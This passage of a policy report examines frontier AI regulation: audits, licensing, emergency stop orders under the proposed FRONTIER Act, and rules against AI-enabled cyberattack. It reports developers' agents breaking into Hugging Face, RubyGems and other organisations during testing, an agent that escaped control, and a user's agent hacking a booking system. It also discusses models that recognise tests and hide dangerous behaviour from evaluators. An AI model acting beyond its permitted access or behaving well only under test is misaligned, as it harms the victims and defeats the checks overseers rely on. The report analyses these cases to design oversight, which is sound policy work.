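Illinois then passed a mandatory audit law by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed it. Advocates had failed to get the same requirement into the California and New York laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The panel seems to have been too pessimistic about whether a state could enact audits, though its forecast about Congress may still prove right. Nobody will know whether the Illinois audits reduce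 risk until some time after they begin.

Romanosky and colleagues suggest that legal safe harbours for researchers, like the protection Bommasani's group wants, could help in the near term. They would give auditors and regulators another source of evidence.

### Objections to outside checks

Developers choose and pay their auditors. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act forbid auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and they forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. But an auditor earning $5 million a year may still fear losing the next contract.

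Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of these factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, so it could collect audit fees in the same way. Rechecking a safety plan would be harder than remeasuring smoke, because a second auditor might reasonably disagree about whether the plan is adequate.

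There may also be too few qualified auditors. If 12 developers each needed ten auditors for three months a year, the work would occupy 30 people full-time. Assessing six very large developers continuously, with a team of 15 for each, would occupy another 90. Those numbers are manageable for a government, but many suitable people work for AI companies or own shares in them. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter expected it to cover only 5 to 15 developers, but wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

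Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because auditors can inspect sensitive material at the developer's offices under confidentiality rules. The greater danger is that developers will use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal and state officials who thought a redaction in a verification report was too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it. In Illinois, even the attorney general receives only a redacted version of the audit report.

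Some disclosures could help an attacker, such as a description of how a user bypassed a model's safeguards. Illinois therefore exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in January 2029. But another developer whose model has the same flaw needs a warning within days. The Act lets officials pass reports to other parts of government but has no procedure for alerting other developers. A legislature could add a procedure for sending warnings that describe the flaw without explaining how to exploit it.

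In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues raise wider doubts about the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They warn that a rule may not match the harm it is meant to prevent, or may serve one public value at the expense of another. They also ask which agency would enforce such rules, how to stop their scope from growing, and what standards regulators could apply when experts have not agreed on any. The frontier laws partly address enforcement and scope by naming an agency and covering few developers, but they do much less to address standards.

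### What an auditor can certify without an agreed test

A financial auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence can decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts. An AI auditor should be able to do the same for a risk that nobody knows how to measure, while still certifying narrower facts.

For loss of control, an auditor could certify that Cedar's logs were complete, that staff investigated every alert, and that Cedar passed a shutdown drill. The auditor could also report that an agent made no escape attempts in a stated number of simulated tasks, but not that the agent was safe in real use, because the agent might have recognised the simulations. Assessors can measure more for cyberattack and biological weapons, including how well a model completes a simulated attack or how often it refuses dangerous requests, but they still cannot turn those results into a reliable probability of catastrophe.

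A certificate based on a weak test can create false confidence. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and an assessment passes 95% of the safe ones but also 60% of the dangerous ones. Of every 1,000 models, 855 safe ones and 60 dangerous ones would pass. A certified model would still have a 6.6% chance of being dangerous, not much below the original 10%.

A useful certificate would therefore state which version of the model the auditor examined, what tests it ran, what it assumed and which risks it could not judge. The FRONTIER Act would require verification reports to describe their methods and limitations. But it would require the verifying organization to sign an opinion on whether the developer's corrective actions were adequate. It does not expressly let the organization answer that nobody can yet tell whether they were adequate.

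## Requiring permission in advance or keeping a power to stop

Reports and audits can show that a model is dangerous, but they don't keep it off the market. To do that, a government can license models in advance or keep a power to issue emergency orders. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that its model is safe enough before releasing it, while an emergency order requires the government to show that the model is dangerous.

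The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case. Suppose a developer cannot show that its new agent will stay under control, and the government cannot show that it won't. Under licensing, the developer cannot release the agent, but it can if the government has only an emergency power to stop releases. Evidence will usually settle such a dispute when the danger is familiar, but when the risk is speculative, the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

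### How drug approval works

Many proposals to license AI take drug approval as their model. A US company with a new drug first sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for human trials. It can start the trials after 30 days unless the agency objects. The company usually begins with a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose, moves on to perhaps a few hundred patients, and finishes with larger trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA doctors, chemists and statisticians then review the results, typically for ten months to a year. Approval covers a particular product for a stated use.

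Under a 1938 law, a US company had to submit safety data for a new drug but could start selling it if the FDA didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its data were incomplete. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress made companies wait for the FDA's approval and prove that their drugs worked.

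Drug approval relies on an agreed trial design, a defined product and a regulator able to judge the results. Scientists broadly accept that a well-run randomised trial shows what a drug does. The tablets a pharmacy sells contain the same compound at the same dose as those in the trial. The FDA's thousands of staff can compare each application with decades of earlier ones.

### Whether frontier AI meets those conditions

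In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who also co-wrote *Dark Speculation*, define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes permission depend at least partly on the results. They conclude, for four reasons, that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly.

It is hard to define the product that a licence covers, because a developer can retrain a model after approval, connect it to new tools or let it work for longer on each task. Any of these changes could make the model more dangerous. Requiring a new licence for every change would soon give the regulator more applications than it could handle, but if no change required one, the models in use would soon differ from those the regulator had approved.

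The harms are also very uncertain. If a trial gives a drug to 3,000 people and none suffers liver failure, the researchers can be 95% confident that it causes liver failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar patients. Regulators can't estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because there is only one society to release a model into. They have to test models for warning signs instead, without knowing how well those signs predict the harm.

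Carpenter and Ezell's other two reasons concern who is harmed and who is responsible. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the patients who take it, whereas an AI model can harm people who never used it. Several firms may also share the work of training a model, adapting it and building it into a product, so a licence for one of them may not cover the step that creates the danger.

The two researchers don't rule out approval. They think regulators could learn from other kinds of AI regulation, and that better tests could remove some of the obstacles. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and proposes two approvals for the largest projects, one before training and one before release. But it too recommends groundwork first, listing three steps as urgent and four more that governments should seriously pursue before requiring approval for frontier models.

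It also points out that by May 2024 the FDA had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. A regulator can evidently judge AI products with a narrow purpose. Software that looks for strokes on brain scans, for instance, can be checked against scans that doctors have already diagnosed. There is no comparable set of known answers for most of what people might do with a general-purpose model.

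### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a plan for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, but neither proposal became law.

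Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in December 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to run tests designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and send in the results. The office could then have reviewed the model for up to 90 days and prohibited its release if it posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

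The bill is closer to the drug law of 1938 than to today's. It let the office choose whether to review a model and banned the release only of models the office had prohibited, so a developer could go ahead if the office did nothing. The bill didn't expressly make developers wait for a review to finish, although the Commerce Secretary could have set a timetable by regulation. The 90 days would have started only when the office accepted the developer's notice, so a cautious official might have gained time much as Kelsey did.

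The tests in S. 5616 would also have compared what a person could do with and without the model, which answers the complaint that AI policy ignores marginal risk. They would have covered models designed specifically for biology or chemistry, which the FRONTIER Act can miss. But the bill prohibited the office from requiring tests for any other danger, including loss of control. It also applied only when a model left the developer's custody, so it would not have required a review before OpenAI tested the agent that escaped in July 2026.

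In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The tests would cover weapons, loss of control and "scheming behavior." Release would depend mainly on taking part in the tests, with no clear standard for passing them. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight.

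More recent Senate talks have moved towards a power to block releases. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September 2026 that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing one that companies could challenge in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, and send in government auditors. That would place part of the burden on the developer without requiring a licence. Trump said at the time that existing powers were adequate. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January, so they will still need some Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate.

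### The cost of two kinds of error

A licensing authority can approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Whether licensing is worthwhile depends on how often the authority makes each mistake and how much harm each mistake does.

Suppose a test before release catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly holds back 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model costs $100 billion, and that delaying a safe model worth $8 billion a year to its users costs them about $2 billion over three months. The table shows the result for 1,000 models.

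| Share of models that are dangerous | Harm avoided | Cost of wrongful delays | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 stopped, $800 billion | 99 held, $198 billion | Gain of $602 billion |
| 1 in 400 | 2 stopped, $200 billion | About 100 held, $200 billion | About even |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 stopped on average, $80 billion | About 100 held, $200 billion | Loss of $120 billion |

If p is the share of models that are dangerous, licensing avoids an average of 0.8 × p × $100 billion in harm per model and costs an average of 0.1 × (1 − p) × $2 billion in wrongful delays. These amounts are equal when about 1 in 400 models is dangerous.

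The example leaves out the delay to every other model. If the review cost each developer a further $100 million, the breakeven would rise to about 1 in 270. The example also leaves out that developers who expect a test may make their models safer beforehand. Licensing would then prevent some harm from models it didn't stop, as well as from those it did.

### When nobody knows how good the test is

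To measure the test's 80% detection rate, researchers need models that they already know to be dangerous. They can do this fairly well for cyberattack, for example by removing a capable model's safeguards, confirming that it can break into a practice network, and checking whether the licensing test flags it. Even then the result may be imprecise. If the test caught eight of ten such models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, which would put the breakeven between about 1 in 220 and 1 in 490.

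Nobody has a confirmed example of a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophic loss of control. Researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave and test those, but a test that catches them might miss a model that had learned to hide the same behaviour. If the test detected 10% of dangerous models, the benefits of licensing would exceed its costs only if more than about 1 model in 50 was dangerous. If every dangerous model recognised the test and behaved well during it, licensing would prevent no harm, and the government would spend an average of $200 million per model on wrongful delays.

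The regulator doesn't know what share of models are dangerous or what share of those the test would catch. Multiplying the two gives the share of reviews that would stop a dangerous release. With these costs, that share must be at least about 1 in 500 for licensing to be worthwhile. A supporter who thinks 1 model in 50 is dangerous needs the test to catch only a tenth of them. A sceptic who thinks the figure is 1 in 1,000 would reject licensing even with a perfect test. No past cases can show which of them is right, and changing the assumed size of the harm makes the dispute worse because it also changes the threshold. If a dangerous release cost $10 trillion, licensing would have to stop only one for every 50,000 models reviewed.

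Regulators can do more about the cost of wrongful delays. Even without having seen a catastrophe, they can learn how often a test holds up models that later prove harmless and how long it takes to clear them. If a quick second review cut wrongful holds from 10% to 1%, the breakeven in the original example would fall from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 4,000. Cutting the cost of each wrongful delay from $2 billion to $200 million would have much the same effect. A licensing system for speculative harms is therefore much easier to defend if it clears safe models quickly.

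The test required for a licence could still fail to detect any danger. Licensing is easiest to justify where researchers can check the test against known dangers, as they partly can for cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. For loss of control, a licence would currently show little more than that the developer had run the available tests.

### Incumbents, delay and capacity

Licensing can protect large companies from competition, because much of the cost of an application is the same for everyone. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, that would be 0.04% of the $50 billion that Cedar, the largest of the three invented developers, has spent on AI, but 1% of the $2 billion spent by its smaller rival Birch. An established developer can also help write the tests and may design them around its own methods. When Altman asked for licensing in 2023, critics suspected he wanted to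 limit competition. A legislature could lower fees for smaller applicants, but giving them easier tests would be dangerous, because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large one's.

Review under S. 5616 could have taken more than nine months if a developer used every stage. A developer whose model the office had prohibited could have asked for a second review of up to 90 days, then appealed to the Commerce Secretary, who would have had another 90 days. Officials also have a reason to be slow, because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a product that causes a disaster than for delaying a useful one. In cybersecurity, delay also has a safety drawback, because it keeps new models from defenders as well as attackers.

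The office would also have needed enough experts. S. 5616 authorised $50 million and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. Analysts expect the number of models above 10²⁶ operations to grow from about 30 in 2027 to more than 200 in 2030. If they are right, the office would have faced more than 50 new models a year, at least one for each of those 50 people. It could have reviewed only the most worrying models, but would have had to choose them largely from the developers' own test results.

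### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

An emergency power avoids most of these costs because it affects only the models the government decides to stop. The US government has already stopped two models without a law written for the purpose. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to them on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. But export law is meant to control which foreigners can obtain a technology, so it's an awkward way to decide whether a model is too dangerous for anyone to run.

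The July text of the FRONTIER Act, before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a dedicated procedure for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike S. 5616, the Act would cover a model still inside the developer's laboratory. An order could apply to a single use or group of customers, and would normally extend to later versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs.

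The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there was no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and give the developer the chance afterwards. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

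A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would need to issue a final order, supported by a written finding that gives the facts and main reasons. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the situation at the time. The Secretary would have to lift an order early if the risk had passed or the developer had met the conditions stated in it.

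Suppose the bill had become law and Cedar received a provisional order, without notice, on 1 April 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 April | Cedar must stop using the model |
| 11 April | Last day for Cedar to request a hearing |
| 11 May | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if Cedar asked on 11 April |
| 12 May | The Secretary issues a final order, and Cedar can go to court |
| 16 May | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final one |
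| 10 August | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. The government would formally bear the burden of proof, but the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer and would make the final decision, including whether the government had met that burden.

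No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. Cedar would therefore wait 41 days before a judge could look at the evidence. With revenue of about $20 billion a year, it could lose more than $2 billion in that time if the order stopped all its sales. The federal district court in Washington would then hear the case quickly, but filing it would not suspend the order. The court could overturn the order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, and under that standard judges usually defer to an agency that has explained its reasoning.

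Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, ten times the maximum for breaching the bill's reporting duties. Wilful violators could also face up to ten years in prison. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not apply to someone who had already downloaded the model's weights and was running them independently.

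The procedure would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from limiting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The export controls of June 2026 might still be lawful if they had a different purpose, so a government that wanted to avoid the hearing could look for another reason to act. If Congress passed both bills, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power, would need wording to override this restriction.

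### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a bill under which the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to do so. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company was showing a draft to members of Congress, and a law firm's summary from November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes the main terms. The department would have to show that the danger was foreseeable and close at hand, and that the possible harm exceeded the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's list, this one doesn't mention chemical or nuclear weapons.

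Anthropic has an interest here, since it would be subject to the law. Requiring a judge to approve each order would make it harder for the government to interrupt the company's business. The draft would also override some state AI laws, on much the same subjects as the July text of the FRONTIER Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

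Anthropic also has a better reason to want a judge involved. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned federal agencies from using its technology and labelled it a supply-chain risk, after the company publicly criticised the Pentagon's terms for using its models. In March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both measures, finding that they appeared "designed to punish Anthropic" rather than to protect national security, as FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* reports. An official with the same motive could use a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act to shut down a company's main product for weeks before a court could examine the evidence.

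Requiring a judge's approval need not slow the process, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. The harder problem is that a judge has no technical staff and may be reluctant to shut down a product worth billions based on a prediction. The standard of proof therefore matters at least as much as who signs the order, and Baker Botts' summary doesn't specify it.

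Combining the two proposals seems better than adopting either alone. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within, say, seven days. The government could then act as fast as under the FRONTIER Act, and a wrongful order would cost Cedar about $400 million in lost sales instead of more than $2 billion.

### Whether anyone could show "imminent" danger in time

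The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of harm that could be years away. A model that might help someone build a weapon in 2030 arguably presents a risk today. "Imminent" would then add almost nothing, and the Secretary could use the emergency power much like a licensing authority's veto. A developer would reply that "imminent" ordinarily means the harm is about to happen, and a court might agree. This narrower reading creates difficulties for each of the three risks.

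A cyberattack could be over before anyone signed an order. A computer worm that doubled the number of machines it had infected every 20 minutes would go from one machine to about 260,000 in six hours. The government would also have to know which model was responsible, because an order must name the model and its developer. Outsiders did not know where to send an order during the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure in July 2026 and OpenAI's admission. An order would be more useful against an agent that kept attacking new targets from its developer's own computers.

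A model may help someone build a biological weapon long before the danger looks imminent. If an attacker gets help in January and releases a pathogen in September, an order in August would come seven months too late. To prevent that help, the Secretary would have to act when tests showed that the model could provide it, without knowing of any plot and perhaps before there was an attacker.

Because a loss of control over AI would be unprecedented, the evidence for stopping a system might consist of a few strange incidents and an argument about what they mean. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes, but a government might not get a second chance to stop an AI system that had copied itself elsewhere. A stop order based on theory alone would be vulnerable in court, and documented attempts to evade monitoring would give it a better chance, even if nobody could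 say how likely a catastrophe was.

Congress could reduce all these difficulties by defining a harm as "imminent" if the Secretary shows that waiting for the ordinary process would probably make it too late to prevent the harm. An order could then stop a model that gave serious help with a pathogen, even if the attack was likely to be months away. The Secretary would still need evidence of the danger, so the emergency power wouldn't become a licensing requirement.

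An emergency power also gives developers a worse incentive than licensing does. Under licensing, a developer has to look for evidence about its model's safety before it can sell the model, whereas fear of an emergency order may lead it to avoid tests whose results the Secretary could use against it. The power therefore needs to be paired with testing and reporting duties, and the FRONTIER Act has some of both. The very largest developers would also face referrals from their verification organizations.

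### Whether the proposed office could do the job

The Secretary of Commerce would make the final decision on an emergency order but would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would write most of the Act's rules and receive the incident reports. The July text creates the post in a single line of its definitions, and the Secretary would fill it without a Senate vote. Under S. 5616, by contrast, the president would have nominated the head of the review office, subject to Senate confirmation, and the staff would have needed expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

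The bill authorises no budget for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts at competitive salaries. The June 2026 discussion draft it grew from had provided both, including $100 million a year for three years for the government's existing centre for testing AI models. The new office would have only 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, verification organizations and changes to models. If a dangerous model appeared during that time, the same few people might also have to advise the Secretary on it.

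A stop order requires fewer staff than licensing, because the office doesn't have to judge every model. But the office needs people who can understand an unfamiliar system within days, and it can't recruit them once an emergency has begun. The bill also gives the Secretary a reason not to prepare. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary must apply any relevant assessment methods the Secretary has published. If there are none, the Secretary doesn't have to produce a technical assessment. Congress could require the Secretary to publish such methods within a year and revise them regularly, and could fund a permanent team to practise using them on current models.

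## Putting the tools together for AI-enabled cyberattack

An emergency order may come too late to stop a cyberattack, so regulators need tools that work earlier or don't depend on knowing which model was involved. They can choose these tools with more confidence than they can for biological weapons or loss of control, because the evidence on AI-enabled cyberattacks includes both test results and attacks on real victims.

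### Evidence from tests and from misuse

On 28 September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported how two OpenAI models behaved in simulated networks with the company's cyber safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did the same in 6.3% of runs. The rate in real use could be much lower, because the safeguards would be on and real networks have staff watching for intruders.

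On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a Critical model might, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's rating of its own model isn't independent evidence, but the company had a commercial reason to choose a lower rating, because a Critical rating restricts who can use the model.

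In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 newer models had beaten that trend, and AISI estimated that a related measure, the length of software task that models complete 80% of the time, was doubling every 4.2 months. If a law takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force, models would by then handle tasks 8 times as long at the slower rate and about 50 times as long at the faster one. At either rate, a rule that lists today's dangerous abilities would be out of date.

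Criminals and governments already use these models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, though Claude also exaggerated its findings. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Outsiders cannot check these figures, but both cases show that a developer running its own model can sometimes detect misuse.

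### Intrusions by developers' own agents

Several intrusions in 2026 had no criminal behind them. The table draws mainly on an account by the law firm Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

| Who was affected | When | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a registry of software packages | May 2026 | It paused new sign-ups after an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating |
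| Hugging Face | July 2026 | It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later |
| Three organisations | Before 30 July 2026 | Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken in during security tests |
| Government and United Nations websites | Reported in autumn 2026 | Agents targeted an Australian government site containing health information. Reports also describe attempted hacks of two US agencies and more than 16,500 scans of the UN's site |

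OpenAI calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe activity of this kind it has identified from its models, and attributes it mainly to a research model that only its own staff could use. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, hundreds of agents took part. They carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. OpenAI has since notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' behaviour.

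Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not noticed the intrusion. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) explains that Anthropic found it by reviewing its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure. A victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't repair the damage, warn its customers or sue. California and New York require developers to report incidents to government offices, so a legislature should also make developers tell the victims.

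The intrusions have already led to legal action. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Florida's attorney general sued the company and Sam Altman personally, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded in October that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about security incidents.

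### Three cases that need different rules

When police cannot reach a criminal who uses a model to attack a company, the law has to rely on the model's developer, which can refuse requests and close accounts, and on the people who make and run the systems under attack.

An AI agent can cause damage that nobody wanted, including its deployer, the person or business that puts it to work. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an Australian asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. As the deployer, he could have restricted what the agent was able to do, and its developer could have trained it not to break into systems.

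When a developer's own agent breaks into another company during testing, the developer is the only party that could have contained the agent. The victim can improve its defences, but it has no say in how the developer runs its tests.

| | Criminal uses a model | Deployer's agent causes damage | Developer's agent breaks in during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent it? | Developer, software makers and the target | Deployer and developer | Developer |
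| Can the victim trace it? | Rarely | Often, if the deployer keeps records | Yes, if the developer admits it or must report it |
| Can someone pay? | Rarely | Depends on the deployer's size | Yes, for ordinary losses |
| Main tools | Access checks and security duties | Limits on what agents can do, and liability | Containment duties, incident reports and liability |

### Why a ban would also disarm defenders

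Defenders and attackers need the same skill at finding software flaws, and a model has to recognise insecure code to avoid writing it. A developer that trained this skill out of its models would therefore make them worse at programming and defence.

Suppose a new model can find 60 of the undiscovered flaws in a widely used program. If a government bans developers from offering that skill to anyone, all 60 may still be there a year later, when attackers download an equally capable foreign model. But if defenders can use the new model during that year, they can find those flaws first. If the manufacturer then fixes them and 90% of customers install the fixes, attackers can use the flaws against only the other 10%.

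The example assumes the manufacturer can keep up with repairs, which is one reason to give defenders access early. It doesn't show that everyone should have the skill on the same day, because attackers need only one working flaw, while defenders have to repair each flaw and wait for customers to update.

### Identity checks and tiered access

Under tiered access, a developer gives its strongest cyber tools only to people it has vetted. OpenAI limited Astra's full abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A middle tier could let a hospital's security staff test the hospital's network after the developer confirms their identities and the hospital's consent.

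Identity checks leave a record that police can use later, but criminals can get past them with stolen identities or by taking over an approved customer's account. The developer therefore has to keep watching for misuse after it approves someone. Mistaken refusals also do harm. If 50,000 defenders apply, the developer wrongly rejects 4% of them, and each rejected applicant looks after ten organisations, then 20,000 organisations lose the extra protection.

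Developers currently decide who can use their models' strongest cyber abilities. They may favour large customers over the volunteers who maintain free software that thousands of companies depend on, and who may have no employer to vouch for them. A strict developer may also lose customers to a lax one. A legislature could address both problems with a trigger rule. Once a model reached a stated level in cyber tests, its developer would have to check users of its strongest abilities against criteria set by a regulator, keep records and offer a quick appeal.

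Checking customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because no customer had access to the research model. For internal models, the regulator has to rely on the developer's safety framework and on rules for tests, such as a requirement to confirm before each test that a supposedly isolated environment has no working internet connection.

### Security duties on software makers

A duty to make secure software helps against attackers whichever AI model they use, and even if they use none. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours.

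Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer will have to assess its product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and supply free security updates, usually for at least five years. A manufacturer that breaches the main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act combines a management-based duty to assess risks with a few fixed requirements that suit almost any product.

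The reporting duty covers older products, but the design duties generally won't apply to products that went on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. The Act also exempts volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity. Attackers will therefore have many weakly protected systems to target for years.

AI could also find flaws faster than manufacturers can fix them. A company that fixes ten flaws a month would need six months to fix the 60 that a model might find in a week. The same model may help write the fixes, but engineers still have to test them, since a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. Even a good update protects only the customers who install it. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier.

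### Duties on infrastructure operators

Power companies and hospitals often keep equipment for decades, so they can't rely on better new products. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires operators in 18 sectors to manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents. The United States has separate rules for different industries, and its pipeline rules show how hard it can be to choose the right kind of standard.

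In May 2021 criminals locked data at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast. They had entered through an old account that didn't require a second proof of identity. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. That July the Transportation Security Administration imposed detailed security measures on major pipelines. Operators objected that some of the measures didn't suit their equipment. A year later the agency rewrote the rules to require security outcomes and let operators choose how to achieve them.

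A water company with three employees can't do much with such freedom, and would gain more from shared security staff or public money. Virginia has begun to organise this kind of help. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) describes a governor's directive that sets up a cyber consortium, requires a plan for protecting infrastructure and calls for at least one practice exercise a year. The state will also ask AI companies for the confidential reports they give to regulators in New York and the EU.

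Operators can warn one another about attacks more freely if doing so doesn't expose them to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about flaws and incidents, and the June 2026 discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have renewed it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

### Limits on what agents can do

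The Common Dreams opinion article *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* argues that an agent's duties and restrictions should depend on its powers, such as whether it can spend money or change software. A regulator can check those powers more easily than it can measure intelligence. If a bookkeeping agent can make at most ten payments a day of up to $1,000 each, its mistaken payments can't exceed $10,000 a day.

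This works only if other software enforces the limit. The Australian user presumably never gave his agent permission to remove someone from a class, but the booking system apparently let it do so. A person could approve each step of high-impact actions, but Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told senators that agents often do too much, too fast, for detailed human supervision.

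The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for using agents securely and identifying them on a company's network. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that NIST would have a year to write them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would press companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. A separate Senate bill, S. 5051, would have NIST identify or develop ways to verify who an agent is acting for and what it has done. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects disputes over who pays when an agent misunderstands an ambiguous instruction or is manipulated.

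### The June 2026 executive order

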